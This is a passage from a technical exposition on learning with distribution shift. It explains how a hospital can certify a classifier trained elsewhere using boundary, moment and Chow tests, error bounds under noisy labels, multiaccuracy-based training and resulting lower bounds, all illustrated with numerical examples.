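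Acceptance limits how often the two halfspaces can disagree. We can write the true direction as $w^*=\cos\theta\,\hat w+\sin\theta\,v$, where $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $\hat w$. The halfspaces can disagree about $x$ only if the second term contributes at least as much to $w^*\cdot x$ as the first, which requires $|v\cdot x|\ge|\hat w\cdot x|/\tan\theta$. For a patient outside the band, $|\hat w\cdot x|$ is more than 0.02, so $|v\cdot x|$ must be more than 20. If the average of $(v\cdot x)^2$ is at most 2, this can happen for no more than $2/20^2=0.5\%$ of the records. Even if the halfspaces also disagree on all of the 5% inside the band, they disagree on at most 5.5% of B's records.

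The second check should average the matrix $xx^\top$ without subtracting the mean, because the proof uses the average of $(v\cdot x)^2$. A covariance matrix is usually computed after subtracting the mean, and that version is not enough. Suppose B's patients are Gaussian, except that B's software adds 1,000 to a coordinate perpendicular to $\hat w$. The covariance matrix and the band stay the same, so the data would pass both checks. But if the true direction tilts by 0.001 towards that coordinate, every patient's true score rises by about 1, and the true rule disagrees with $\hat w$ on 34% of patients. The largest eigenvalue of the uncentred matrix would be about a million, so B would reject. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the uncentred matrix in one of their later tests.

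The exponent $2/3$ balances the two parts of the bound. A band of half-width $b$ contains about $0.8b$ of a Gaussian population, and the bound for patients outside it is $2\theta^2/b^2$. When $b$ is of order $\theta^{2/3}$, both parts are too. The certified error is therefore much larger than the angle. An angle of 0.001 means A's model is wrong for only 3 in 10,000 of A's patients, but the test guarantees only that its error on B's sample is at most 5.5%.

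In return, B needs few records. With $d=100$ and a Gaussian population, 2,000 records pass each check with probability at least 99%. Neither $\hat w$ nor $w^*$ depends on B's sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 99%, the disagreement rate in B's whole population is at most 3.4 percentage points higher than in the sample. In the realizable setting, 2,000 unlabelled records are enough to certify an error below 9%, provided that A's direction is as accurate as claimed. To reach that accuracy, A needs roughly $d/0.0003$, or about 300,000, labelled records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The other test gives a bound proportional to the angle itself, but at $\theta=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$ its proof requires at least $10^{16}$ records from B.

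### Disagreement regions

In the realizable setting, B can also count every patient whose label A's data leave open. For a classifier $f$ and a margin $\epsilon'$, Klivans and colleagues define the disagreement region $R_{\epsilon'}(f)$ as the set of all $x$ for which the class contains two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$f_1(x)\ne f_2(x),\qquad \Pr_D[f_1\ne f]\le\epsilon',\qquad \Pr_D[f_2\ne f]\le\epsilon'.$$

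A trains a classifier $\hat f$ with no training errors, using enough records that $\hat f$ and $f^*$ disagree on at most a fraction $\epsilon'$ of its patients. Both classifiers then satisfy the condition for $f=\hat f$, so they give the same label to every patient outside $R_{\epsilon'}(\hat f)$. B rejects if more than a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of its records fall in this region. If B accepts, the test error is at most $\epsilon/2$ plus a sampling error. The argument doesn't use geometry, so it applies to any class for which B can decide whether a record lies in the region.

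The learner is complete only if the region is small at A. The disagreement coefficient measures this:

$$\kappa(\epsilon_0)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\ \sup_{\epsilon'>\epsilon_0}\frac{\Pr_D[x\in R_{\epsilon'}(f)]}{\epsilon'} .$$

The coefficient comes from active learning, where an algorithm chooses which records an expert labels and saves effort by choosing only those in the disagreement region. For age thresholds on a population spread evenly across ages, the region extends $\epsilon'$ to each side of the threshold, so the coefficient is 2.

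The theorem of Klivans and colleagues requires an $\epsilon'$ with $\epsilon'\kappa(\epsilon')\le\epsilon/2$. Up to logarithms and constants, A then needs $V/\epsilon'$ labelled records, where $V$ is the VC dimension, and B needs $V/\epsilon+1/\epsilon^2$ unlabelled ones. B's rejection threshold is also $\epsilon/2$, so it is safer to choose $\epsilon'$ with $\epsilon'\kappa(\epsilon')\le\epsilon/4$. Otherwise sampling error alone could make B reject a population identical to A's.

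For homogeneous halfspaces, a patient is in the region if $|\hat w\cdot x|$ is less than about $\theta$ times the length of $x$. A Gaussian record has length about $\sqrt d$, so the region is much larger than the disagreement with any single halfspace. With $d=100$ and $\theta=0.01$, each halfspace at that angle disagrees with $\hat w$ on 0.3% of A's patients, but the region contains about 8% of them. The coefficient is about $2.5\sqrt d$, or 25, so A must locate the boundary more precisely as the number of measurements grows. Klivans and colleagues' learner for this case uses $(d/\epsilon)^{3/2}$ labelled records and $d/\epsilon+1/\epsilon^2$ unlabelled ones, again up to constants and logarithms. At $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 32,000 from A and 1,100 from B.

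### When one label is rare

For halfspaces that need not pass through the origin, the disagreement region can be very large. Klivans and colleagues consider a boundary at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. When $d=100$, that distance is 10 and fewer than one in $10^{23}$ Gaussian patients is positive. All of A's labels will be negative whatever the boundary's direction, so A learns nothing about it. Any patient whose record has length 10 or more is in the region, because a halfspace pointing towards the patient gives the label $+1$ and one pointing the opposite way gives $-1$. About half of a Gaussian population has records that long. B would therefore reject even if its patients were exactly like A's, and shrinking the region would take more than $10^{21}$ labelled records.

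But A doesn't need the direction to see that predicting "negative" for everyone is a good rule at A. It is also a good rule at B unless many of B's patients are far from the origin in one particular direction, and B can check this with moments. Klivans and colleagues therefore divide the problem into two cases:

1. If almost all of A's labels are equal, B compares its low-degree moments with those of the Gaussian. The learner returns the constant classifier if they match, and otherwise rejects.
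2. If both labels are common enough, A estimates the direction and the threshold. B counts the patients whom some halfspace with nearly the same direction and threshold would label differently, and the learner rejects if their share exceeds a constant times $\epsilon$.

In the first case, suppose B's moments match the Gaussian ones up to degree 4. Then the average of $(v\cdot x)^4$ is 3 in every direction $v$, so at most a fraction $3/\tau^4$ of B's patients are at distance $\tau$ or more in any one direction. For a boundary at distance 4, this is at most 1.2% of patients, compared with 3 in 100,000 at A. Second moments alone give a bound of $1/4^2$, or about 6%, which is enough for $\epsilon=0.1$ and requires 5,151 averages instead of the 4.6 million needed for degree 4. For smaller $\epsilon$, B's moments must match up to a degree proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and A sets the dividing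 line between the cases at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$.

In the second case, A averages $y\,x$ over its labelled records. Under the Gaussian, the components perpendicular to the true direction $w$ cancel in expectation, leaving $2\varphi(\tau)\,w$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\tau$ is the boundary's distance from the origin. A then picks the threshold along the estimated direction that gives the fewest training errors.

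The average becomes very short when one label is rare. Its length is 0.80 for $\tau=0$, 0.11 for $\tau=2$ and 0.0003 for $\tau=4$. The sampling error with $m$ records is about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so with $d=100$, finding the direction to within an angle of 0.01 takes about 1.6 million records for $\tau=0$, 86 million for $\tau=2$ and $10^{13}$ for $\tau=4$. These numbers are all polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, but a hospital would have trouble collecting records well before it reached 1.6 million.

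The whole learner runs in time $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$, far less than the $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ that sandwiching polynomials need. A lower bound shows that SQ algorithms can't do much better. However, the learner needs more than polynomial time only when one label is rare. If each label occurs in at least a share $\epsilon$ of A's patients, the first case never arises and polynomial time is enough. A can check this condition, called balance, by counting its labels.

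### Intersections of halfspaces

Suppose patients are eligible for a drug only if $k$ risk scores all pass their cut-offs. A knows who was eligible but not how the scores weight the 100 measurements. In their paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues have A first look for the $k$-dimensional subspace that contains the weight vectors, since changes perpendicular to it don't affect eligibility.

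One way to find it is to compare how much the eligible patients vary in different directions. They vary as much as everybody else in irrelevant directions, but less in the direction of a score, because the cut-off removes part of the population. For a single halfspace through the origin, the variance in that direction falls from 1 to 0.36. A can therefore take the $k$ directions in which eligible patients vary least. Vempala proposed this method in 2010, but Klivans and colleagues found a gap in his proof. Their corrected version needs a number of labelled records exponential in a polynomial of $k/\epsilon$, unless the intersection satisfies an additional condition. They also use another of Vempala's algorithms, which avoids this requirement for homogeneous halfspaces but takes time $(dk/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$.

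If all $k$ halfspaces are homogeneous, the learner then continues as follows:

1. It lays a fine grid of $(k/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$ candidate directions over the subspace.
2. It runs the test with two checks on B's records for every candidate, and rejects if any test fails.
3. It lists all intersections of $k$ candidate halfspaces that have low training error.
4. It rejects if any two intersections on the list disagree on more than $\epsilon/2$ of B's records, and otherwise returns any one of them.

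The second step guarantees that the intersection on the list whose directions are closest to the true ones has low error at B. The learner can't tell which one this is, but the fourth step makes the choice unimportant by checking that every intersection on the list agrees with the good one on most of B's patients. It measures the discrepancy by comparing all pairs, which is feasible because the list's length, though exponential in $k^2$, doesn't depend on $d$.

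If the cut-offs can be anywhere, one of the $k$ halfspaces may be so far from the origin that hardly any of A's patients fail it. The learner then can't determine that halfspace's direction from A's records. It handles such halfspaces as it does when one label is rare, by checking B's moments up to degree $O(\log(k/\epsilon))$.

#### Testing only the finished model

Two months later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed the need for the grid, the list and the moments. A trains a single intersection $\hat f$, and B checks only that few of its patients are close to any of the $k$ hyperplanes of $\hat f$ and that its records are not too spread out.

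This is enough because, for a balanced convex set, a substantial part of a small ball around any point, inside or outside the set, has the same label as that point. Suppose $\hat f$ misclassifies a patient who is not close to its boundary. Then $\hat f$ gives the same label to everyone in a small ball around that patient. The true rule gives the other label to a substantial part of the ball, so $\hat f$ misclassifies that part too. Unless the ball is far from the origin, this adds a noticeable amount to the training error. If the training error is small enough, $\hat f$ can therefore misclassify only patients who are close to its boundary or far from the origin. This holds for each possible record separately, so it doesn't matter how B's patients are distributed.

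The argument also shows why A should return an intersection of $k$ halfspaces rather than some other accurate model. A learner that returns a classifier from the class itself is called proper. Proper learning lets B find a patient's distance to each hyperplane by computing one score, while the distance to the boundary of a high-degree polynomial is much harder to compute. Also, $\hat f$ and $f^*$ together depend on at most $2k$ directions, so the balls in the argument need only $2k$ dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a small ball contains so small a share of A's patients that $\hat f$ could misclassify all of them without noticeably raising the training error.

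The table compares run-times for balanced intersections with arbitrary cut-offs. The two 2024 papers are the paper on intersections by Klivans and colleagues and the later paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which offers a choice of two tests.

| Learner | Training | Testing at B |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | $d^{O(\log(k/\epsilon))}+\mathrm{poly}(d)\,e^{O(k^6/\epsilon^8)}$ in total | $d^{O(\log(k/\epsilon))}+\mathrm{poly}(d)\,(k/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ |
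| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, simple test | $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,e^{O(k^5/\epsilon)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\epsilon)$ |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, stricter test | $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,(k/\epsilon)^{O(k^3)}$ | $(dk)^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |

For three scores and $\epsilon=0.1$, with all hidden constants set to 1, the exponential factor in training falls from $e^{73{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ to $e^{2{,}430}$ with the simple test and $e^{92}$ with the stricter one. Training is far from feasible in all three cases. With two scores, the stricter test reduces the factor to about $3\times10^{10}$.

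The gain at B is more useful. The older test has a factor of $(k/\epsilon)^{k^2}$, which is $2\times10^{13}$ for three scores. A hospital could run the simple test on a laptop. B computes three scores per patient, which takes 3 million multiplications for 10,000 patients with 100 measurements each, and then checks how widely its records spread.

Training takes many labelled records because the simple test requires so little of B's data. If B knows only that the average of $(v\cdot x)^2$ is about 1 in every direction, a share $\epsilon$ of its patients may have records as long as $\sqrt{2k/\epsilon}$ in the $2k$ relevant directions. For $k=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that length is 7.7, where the Gaussian density is about $e^{-30}$, or $10^{-13}$, times its value at the centre. To be sure of the labels, A must therefore train until its error is at most on the order of $10^{-13}$. The SQ lower bound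 for intersections doesn't rule out this learner, because it applies only to learners that use far fewer labelled records.

### Convex sets that depend on a few directions

A joint normal range for two risk scores may have a curved edge, which no fixed number of halfspaces can describe. Every TDS learner for general convex sets in $d$ dimensions needs a number of records exponential in $d$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that this number grows only polynomially with $d$ if the set is balanced and depends on only $k$ directions.

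Here training must recover the subspace. A returns a classifier $\hat f$ whose $k$ relevant directions are close to those of $f^*$ and which rarely disagrees with $f^*$ at A. B then makes three checks:

1. The largest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ must not be too large.
2. Few patients may have a relevant score above a limit $R$ in absolute value.
3. After B divides the range of the scores into a grid of small cells, no cell may contain many more patients than it would under the Gaussian.

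The first check covers the small error in the directions, as in the test for halfspaces. The third covers the rest. Cells that lie entirely where $\hat f$ and $f^*$ disagree contain few Gaussian patients because A's model is accurate. Cells that touch one of the boundaries also contain few, as long as the boundaries are smooth and the cells are small. Since no cell is much more crowded at B than under the Gaussian, few of B's patients are in either kind of cell, and B doesn't have to know which cells these are.

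With a limit of 3 and cells of width 0.1, the grid has 3,600 cells for two scores, 216,000 for three and 778 million for five. With two scores, about one in 4 million patients drawn from the Gaussian falls in a given corner cell, so B needs many millions of records for a reliable comparison there. Training takes time $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,2^{\mathrm{poly}(k/\epsilon)}$, and testing takes $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,(k/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$.

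### Accepting populations that differ from A's

Completeness alone is not much use to a hospital whose patients always differ a little from A's. A universal TDS learner must accept every test marginal in a chosen family, with the same soundness as before. For intersections of halfspaces, the simple test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues accepts every marginal with two properties:

- *Concentration.* In every direction $v$ of length 1, the average of $(v\cdot x)^4$ is at most a constant.
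- *Anti-concentration.* In every such direction, the density of $v\cdot x$ is at most a constant, so no narrow band contains a large share of the patients.

The family includes distributions with several peaks and also heavy-tailed ones, since only the fourth moment has to be bounded. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that no efficient agnostic learner is known for these distributions, even without shift. A TDS learner can accept them because A does the learning on Gaussian data, and B only has to apply the result.

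Suppose B's patients form two equal clusters, one healthy and one ill, whose scores $\hat w\cdot x$ are centred at $-2$ and $2$ with variance 1. The average of $(\hat w\cdot x)^2$ is 5 instead of 1, so a test that compares moments rejects this population. But only 0.2% of these patients are in the band $|\hat w\cdot x|\le0.02$, compared with 1.6% of a Gaussian population, so the model is safer at B than at A. The test with two checks also rejects, because the largest eigenvalue exceeds its limit of 2. If B raises the limit to 6, the test accepts, and with an angle of 0.001 the guarantee rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%.

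Localization makes this possible because the test only has to cover halfspaces close to $\hat w$. The two clusters have a large discrepancy from a Gaussian because of halfspaces that cut through a cluster, and those are not close to $\hat w$. For the halfspaces that are close, it is enough that few patients are near the boundary and few have extreme records, and many populations meet both conditions.

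A larger family requires a more accurate model. For convex sets in $k$ directions, Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculate how often $\hat f$ and $f^*$ may disagree at A. The last column of the table uses $k=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with all constants set to 1.

| Marginals that the test must accept | Disagreement allowed at A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian only | $(\epsilon/k)^{O(1)}$ | 0.05 |
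| Isotropic log-concave with tails as light as the Gaussian's | $\epsilon^{O(k)}$ | 0.01 |
| All isotropic log-concave | $e^{-O(k^2\log^2(1/\epsilon))}$ | $6\times10^{-10}$ |
| Bounded fourth moments and densities | $e^{-O(k^2/\epsilon)}$ | $4\times10^{-18}$ |

Training time for the last family is doubly exponential in $k^2/\epsilon$, so the result is about what is possible in principle. The result in the second row is more promising because a hospital could reach a disagreement of 1%.

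Even the broadest family leaves out some ordinary hospital data. If one entry is a yes-or-no answer, or if every patient at B has the same value for some measurement, that coordinate has no bounded density. The learner may still accept such a population, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Choosing between boundary tests and moment tests

The type of record often determines which test to use. Boundary tests rely on distances, and their guarantees assume that A's measurements are continuous and roughly Gaussian. For decision trees or circuits on yes-or-no entries, the available tests compare moments or Chow parameters.

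For continuous records, the choice of test depends largely on how noisy the labels are. A single homogeneous halfspace can be tested near its boundary with any amount of noise, though the guarantee then has a constant factor in front of $\lambda$. Intersections of halfspaces are far more sensitive to noise, because a few wrong labels can hide a piece of the boundary that matters at B. For three halfspaces and $\epsilon=0.1$, again with constants set to 1, the simple boundary test keeps its guarantee of $O(\epsilon)$ only if $\lambda$ is below about $10^{-13}$, and the stricter one needs $\lambda$ below $4\times10^{-5}$. The Chow test tolerates a $\lambda$ of about 0.1. It also works for any model, whereas a boundary test needs one with a simple boundary.

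With nearly noise-free labels and a few halfspaces, the boundary test is much less demanding for B than a moment test. For $k$ halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues bound the degree of the sandwiching polynomials by $\tilde O(k^6/\epsilon^2)$. For three halfspaces and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 73,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even degree 6 is impractical for most hospitals. The boundary test is also better if B expects its patients to differ from A's in harmless ways, since a moment test is likely to reject them. If one label is so rare at A that B can't locate the boundary, B has to check moments, but for moderate $\epsilon$ the second moments may be enough.

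B can also run both kinds of test, each with failure probability $\delta/2$, and use a classifier if either test certifies it. The chance of certifying a bad classifier is still at most $\delta$, and B accepts at least as often as with either test alone.

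## How large the error can be when labels are noisy

If no classifier in the class fits both hospitals' labels, a certificate bounds the error at B only in terms of the joint error $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training and test error that any one classifier in the class achieves. The first general guarantee was an error of at most $32\lambda+\epsilon$. The newest is $\lambda+\epsilon$, and no learner can guarantee much less in terms of $\lambda$ alone.

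### Why the error must depend on $\lambda$

Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. They compare two situations that no learner can tell apart. In both, B's patients are exactly like A's, and A's labels follow a rule $f$ without error.

- In the first situation, B's labels also follow $f$. Then $\lambda=0$, and the learner must accept and return a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$, except with small probability.
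- In the second, every label at B is reversed. A classifier that is right about a record at one hospital is wrong about it at the other, so its two errors add up to 1 and $\lambda=1$.

The learner's input has the same distribution in both situations because it does not include B's labels. In the second situation, the learner therefore also returns a classifier that agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of patients, and this classifier is wrong for at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of B's patients. The theorem holds for any $\delta$ below 1/3 and any class that contains the reverse of each of its classifiers. It rules out every guarantee of the form $(1-2\eta)\lambda+\epsilon$ with $0<\eta<1/2$ and $\epsilon<\eta/2$.

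Klivans and colleagues call their construction contrived, since A's labels are useless for B. But the same argument works when the labels differ only slightly between hospitals. Suppose that patients aged 65 and over return at A, patients aged 60 and over return at B, and 8% of patients at each hospital are between those ages. Then $\lambda=0.08$, because every rule is wrong about each of these patients at one of the hospitals. B's rule could have been the same as A's, so the learner has to return a rule close to A's, which will be wrong for at least $8\%-\epsilon$ of B's patients. In general, if two rules in the class disagree on a share $p$ of patients, $\lambda$ can be $p$ while the error is at least $p-\epsilon$.

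No test on unlabelled inputs can detect such a change in the labelling rule. Moment tests, Chow tests and boundary tests give the same results whether B's patients return from 60 or from 65, however many records B adds. To detect the change, B needs outside knowledge, such as whether it discharges patients earlier than A does, or some labels of its own. By Hoeffding's inequality, if B follows up about 230 randomly chosen patients, it can be 99% confident that a given classifier's error is at most 10 percentage points above its error in that sample, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

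### From $32\lambda$ to $\lambda$

The moment test of 2023 guarantees an error of at most $32\lambda+\epsilon$, which is vacuous once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/32, or about 3%. Klivans and colleagues knew that computing the discrepancy would give a bound of $2\lambda+\epsilon$ with few records, but all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for halfspaces. The Chow test of 2024 guarantees an error of at most $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$. Since opt is never larger than $\lambda$, this is at least as good as $2\lambda+\epsilon$, and an efficient algorithm achieves it for every class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials. In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed the opt term.

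Suppose nothing has changed between A and B, and the best classifier is wrong for 5% of patients at each. Then opt is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.10.

| Method | Guarantee | Value, plus $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Moment test, 2023 | $32\lambda+\epsilon$ | 3.20 (vacuous) |
| Chow test, 2024 | $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ | 0.15 |
| Multiaccurate training with the Chow test, 2026 | $\lambda+\epsilon$ | 0.10 |
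| Ordinary agnostic learning, which assumes no shift | $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ | 0.05 |

The last row is lower because ordinary agnostic learning assumes that the labels follow the same distribution in use as in training, which a TDS learner can't assume. With $\lambda=0.10$, A's labels might also be error-free while B's rule differs from A's on 10% of patients, which would make an error of about 0.10 unavoidable.

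### Why the best fit to A's labels can be a poor choice

Suppose half of A's patients return and nothing in their records predicts which half. Every classifier has a training error of 0.5, so a learner that minimizes training error may choose the rule "everyone returns". If nobody returns at B, this rule is wrong for all of B's patients, so its error there is 1. But $\lambda$ is only 0.5, because the rule "nobody returns" is wrong for half of A's patients and none of B's. Since $\mathrm{opt}$ is also 0.5, the chosen rule's error at B equals $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}$.

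If the classifier instead tosses a coin for each patient, its error rate on B's patients is one half, which equals $\lambda$. Its error rate is also one half if everyone at B returns. No classifier does better in both cases, because one that is wrong for a share $q$ of patients when everyone returns is wrong for a share $1-q$ when nobody does.

Stavropoulos turns this kind of hedging into a general criterion, the shift multiaccuracy error:

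$$\mathrm{SMAE}(\hat f)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\Big(\Pr_{D'}[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]-\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)\Big).$$

The classifier $\hat f$ may be randomized, in which case the probability is also taken over its random choices. If the shift multiaccuracy error is small, $\hat f$ disagrees with each classifier in the class on B's patients at most slightly more often than that classifier is wrong at A. In the example, the shift multiaccuracy error is 0 for the coin toss and 0.5 for "everyone returns", which disagrees with "nobody returns" on every patient at B. The hospitals can estimate both the disagreement rate at B and the classifier's error rate at A, since the first requires only B's records and the second only A's labelled ones.

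#### Two inequalities

When $D'=D$, the shift multiaccuracy error becomes the ordinary multiaccuracy error, written MAE, which depends only on A's data. Let $\mathrm{disc}_{\hat f}$ be the localized discrepancy with the whole class as the neighbourhood. The first inequality is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(\hat f)\le\mathrm{MAE}(\hat f)+\mathrm{disc}_{\hat f}(D,D').$$

The proof starts with any $f$ in the class. Its disagreement with $\hat f$ is at most $\mathrm{disc}_{\hat f}$ higher at B than at A. By the definition of MAE, the disagreement at A is at most $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\mathrm{MAE}(\hat f)$.

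The second inequality bounds the test error:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le\mathrm{SMAE}(\hat f)+\lambda.$$

As in the proof of the standard bound, the test error is at most $\Pr_{D'}[\hat f\ne f^*]+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the classifier that attains $\lambda$. The first term is at most $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f^*)+\mathrm{SMAE}(\hat f)$. The two errors of $f^*$ add up to $\lambda$, so the test error is at most $\lambda+\mathrm{SMAE}(\hat f)$.

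Together, the inequalities give

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le\lambda+\mathrm{MAE}(\hat f)+\mathrm{disc}_{\hat f}(D,D').$$

The standard domain adaptation bound has $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(\hat f)$ in place of $\mathrm{MAE}(\hat f)$. Its proof bounds the disagreement between $\hat f$ and $f^*$ at A by the sum of their training errors, and a learner that competes with the best classifier in the class is only guaranteed a training error near opt. When $\hat f$ is multiaccurate, the training error of $f^*$ alone is enough, and training can make $\mathrm{MAE}(\hat f)$ as small as we like.

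Stavropoulos also shows that the second inequality can't be improved by much for any given $\hat f$. If B's labels follow a rule $f$ from the class, then $\lambda$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)$, and the test error of $\hat f$ is its disagreement with $f$. Choosing the $f$ for which this disagreement most exceeds $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)$ makes the test error exceed $\lambda$ by the full shift multiaccuracy error, or by an amount as close to that as we like.

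### Training for multiaccuracy

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, recall the standard way to train a multiaccurate classifier, which uses an ordinary agnostic learner in rounds. Let $p(x)$, between $-1$ and $1$, be the average label that the randomized classifier gives to a record $x$. Its disagreement with $f$ at A, minus the training error of $f$, is then

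$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

The classifier is therefore multiaccurate if no $f$ in the class correlates with the remaining error $y-p(x)$. One simple version of the method, for a class that contains the reverse of each classifier, has three steps:

1. Start with $p(x)=0$ for every record.
2. Give each of A's records a random label whose average is $(y-p(x))/2$, and use the agnostic learner to look for an $f$ with $\mathbb E[f(x)(y-p(x))]>\epsilon$.
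3. If there is one, replace $p$ with $p+\epsilon f$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each update lowers the average of $(y-p(x))^2$ by at least $2\epsilon^2-\epsilon^2=\epsilon^2$. This average starts at 1 and can't be negative, so there are at most $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, or 100 for $\epsilon=0.1$. B then runs the Chow test on the finished classifier. Since the test also works for randomized classifiers, the $d^{O(k)}$ running time for sandwiching polynomials of degree $k$ still holds.

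In the smoking example, 20% of A's smokers and 10% of its non-smokers return. A classifier that predicts a return with these probabilities disagrees with each of the four rules exactly as often as that rule is wrong at A, so its multiaccuracy error is 0. At B, where smokers make up 50% of patients instead of 30%, its disagreement with the rule "smokers return" rises from 0.31 to 0.45. This increase of 0.14 is the largest for any of the four rules. Since $\lambda=0.43$, the bound on the classifier's test error is $0.43+0.14=0.57$, while the standard bound for the rule "nobody returns" was 0.76. The true errors at B are nearly the same, 0.41 for the randomized classifier and 0.42 for the rule.

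The classifier with the better guarantee can make more errors when nothing has changed. At A, the randomized classifier is wrong for 22% of patients, while "nobody returns" is wrong for 13%. The same happens in the table's example if the 5% of wrong labels occur at random. A classifier that flips the best rule's labels 5% of the time is multiaccurate, but it is wrong for 9.5% of patients, while the best rule is wrong for 5%. If a hospital has good reason to believe the labelling rule is the same at B, it may prefer the ordinary classifier despite its weaker certificate.

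Randomization can also give two patients with identical records different predictions. Stavropoulos notes that this may be unavoidable in general, but that standard techniques can remove the randomness if no single record has a large probability. For example, with 100 continuous measurements, a fixed function of their last digits could replace the coin. This is impossible in the smoking example because it has only two possible records.

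### The link to agnostic learning

Stavropoulos proposes a stricter definition of agnostic TDS learning, in which an accepted classifier must have a shift multiaccuracy error of at most $\epsilon$. One reason is that the older definition has no clear relation to ordinary agnostic learning. Its error bound, $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$, becomes $3\,\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ when there is no shift, which can be much easier to achieve than $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$. For halfspaces under the Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error of $(1+\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ for any constant $\mu>0$, while SQ algorithms need time $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$ to reach $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$. Lower bounds for agnostic learning therefore don't carry over to the older definition.

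Under the stricter definition, a TDS learner that receives more of A's records in place of B's must produce a multiaccurate classifier. If multiaccurate prediction is as hard as agnostic learning, the lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply to TDS learning. It isn't obvious that it is as hard, because some multiaccurate classifiers are no better than guessing.

Casacuberta and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example, simplified here to three yes-or-no findings with all eight combinations equally common. Suppose the true label is the third finding, and the class contains only rules that depend on how many findings are present. The best such rule is the majority rule, which is wrong for 25% of patients. A classifier that reports the first finding has a multiaccuracy error of 0, because a rule that only counts findings disagrees equally often with the first and the third. But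 the first finding is unrelated to the third, so this classifier is wrong for 50% of patients. Its error equals $\lambda$, which is twice opt.

No function of the first finding predicts the third any better. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) proves more generally that transforming the output of a single multiaccurate predictor can't guarantee any advantage over guessing, even if the class contains a rule with an error of 25%. Casacuberta and colleagues get around this by asking for many predictors, each of which depends on the previous ones. They assume access to some algorithm that returns a multiaccurate predictor for any labels on records from $D$, and use it as follows:

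1. Average the predictors received so far, giving slightly more weight to recent ones. Round averages above $\epsilon$ up to $1$ and those below $-\epsilon$ down to $-1$, and stretch the values in between to fill the range.
2. Group patients by the result, rounded to a multiple of $\epsilon$.
3. Obtain a new predictor that is multiaccurate within these groups, and return to step 1.
4. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, measure the error of each round's result from step 1 on fresh labelled records, and return the best.

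Step 3 must handle a single group, but the algorithm works only for the whole population. The procedure therefore keeps the true labels inside the group and gives everyone else random labels drawn from the previous predictor. It repeats this a number of times proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and averages the predictors. Outside the group, the differences between successive predictors add up to the difference between the last and the first, so they have little effect on the average.

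In the example, the first two predictors may be the first and second findings, neither of which helps. But once patients are grouped by how many of these two findings they have, the total count determines whether they have the third. Only the third finding is then multiaccurate within every group, so the algorithm has to return it.

The general proof considers each patient separately and treats the result of step 1 as a guess at the next predictor's value for that patient. A known theorem about this strategy, called "follow the leader", shows that over many rounds the guesses do almost as well as the best fixed prediction for the patient, and therefore almost as well as any classifier in the class. Because each new predictor is multiaccurate within the groups, replacing its values with the true labels barely changes the average error of either the guesses or the classifier. The average error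 of the guesses on the true labels is therefore at most $\mathrm{opt}+O(\epsilon)$.

#### The lower bound for halfspaces

The whole procedure makes a number of calls proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$, and each call needs an accuracy of order $\epsilon^2$. Put the other way round, a TDS learner with error parameter $\epsilon$ gives an agnostic learner with error parameter of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The reduction keeps the marginal $D$ and also works for SQ algorithms. Substituting $\sqrt\epsilon$ into the lower bound $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$ for agnostic learning of halfspaces under the Gaussian gives

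$$d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$$

for TDS learning under the stricter definition, as long as $\epsilon$ isn't too small compared with $1/d$. The best known algorithm takes time $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$. With $d=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is $10^{20}$ steps and the upper bound is $10^{200}$. Either is far more than the 40,000 steps for noise-free labels.

The gap is wider for other classes. For intersections of $k$ halfspaces, the exponent is at least about $\log k+1/\epsilon$ and at most about $k^6/\epsilon^2$. For polynomial threshold functions of degree $q$ that depend on $k$ directions, it is at least about $q^2/\epsilon$ and at most about $q^6k^5/\epsilon^4$.

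This lower bound depends on two preprints from November 2026, one by Stavropoulos and one by Casacuberta and colleagues. Casacuberta and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol suggested the grouping of patients and an early version of the main loop, which they then simplified and generalized.

### How many records a test needs

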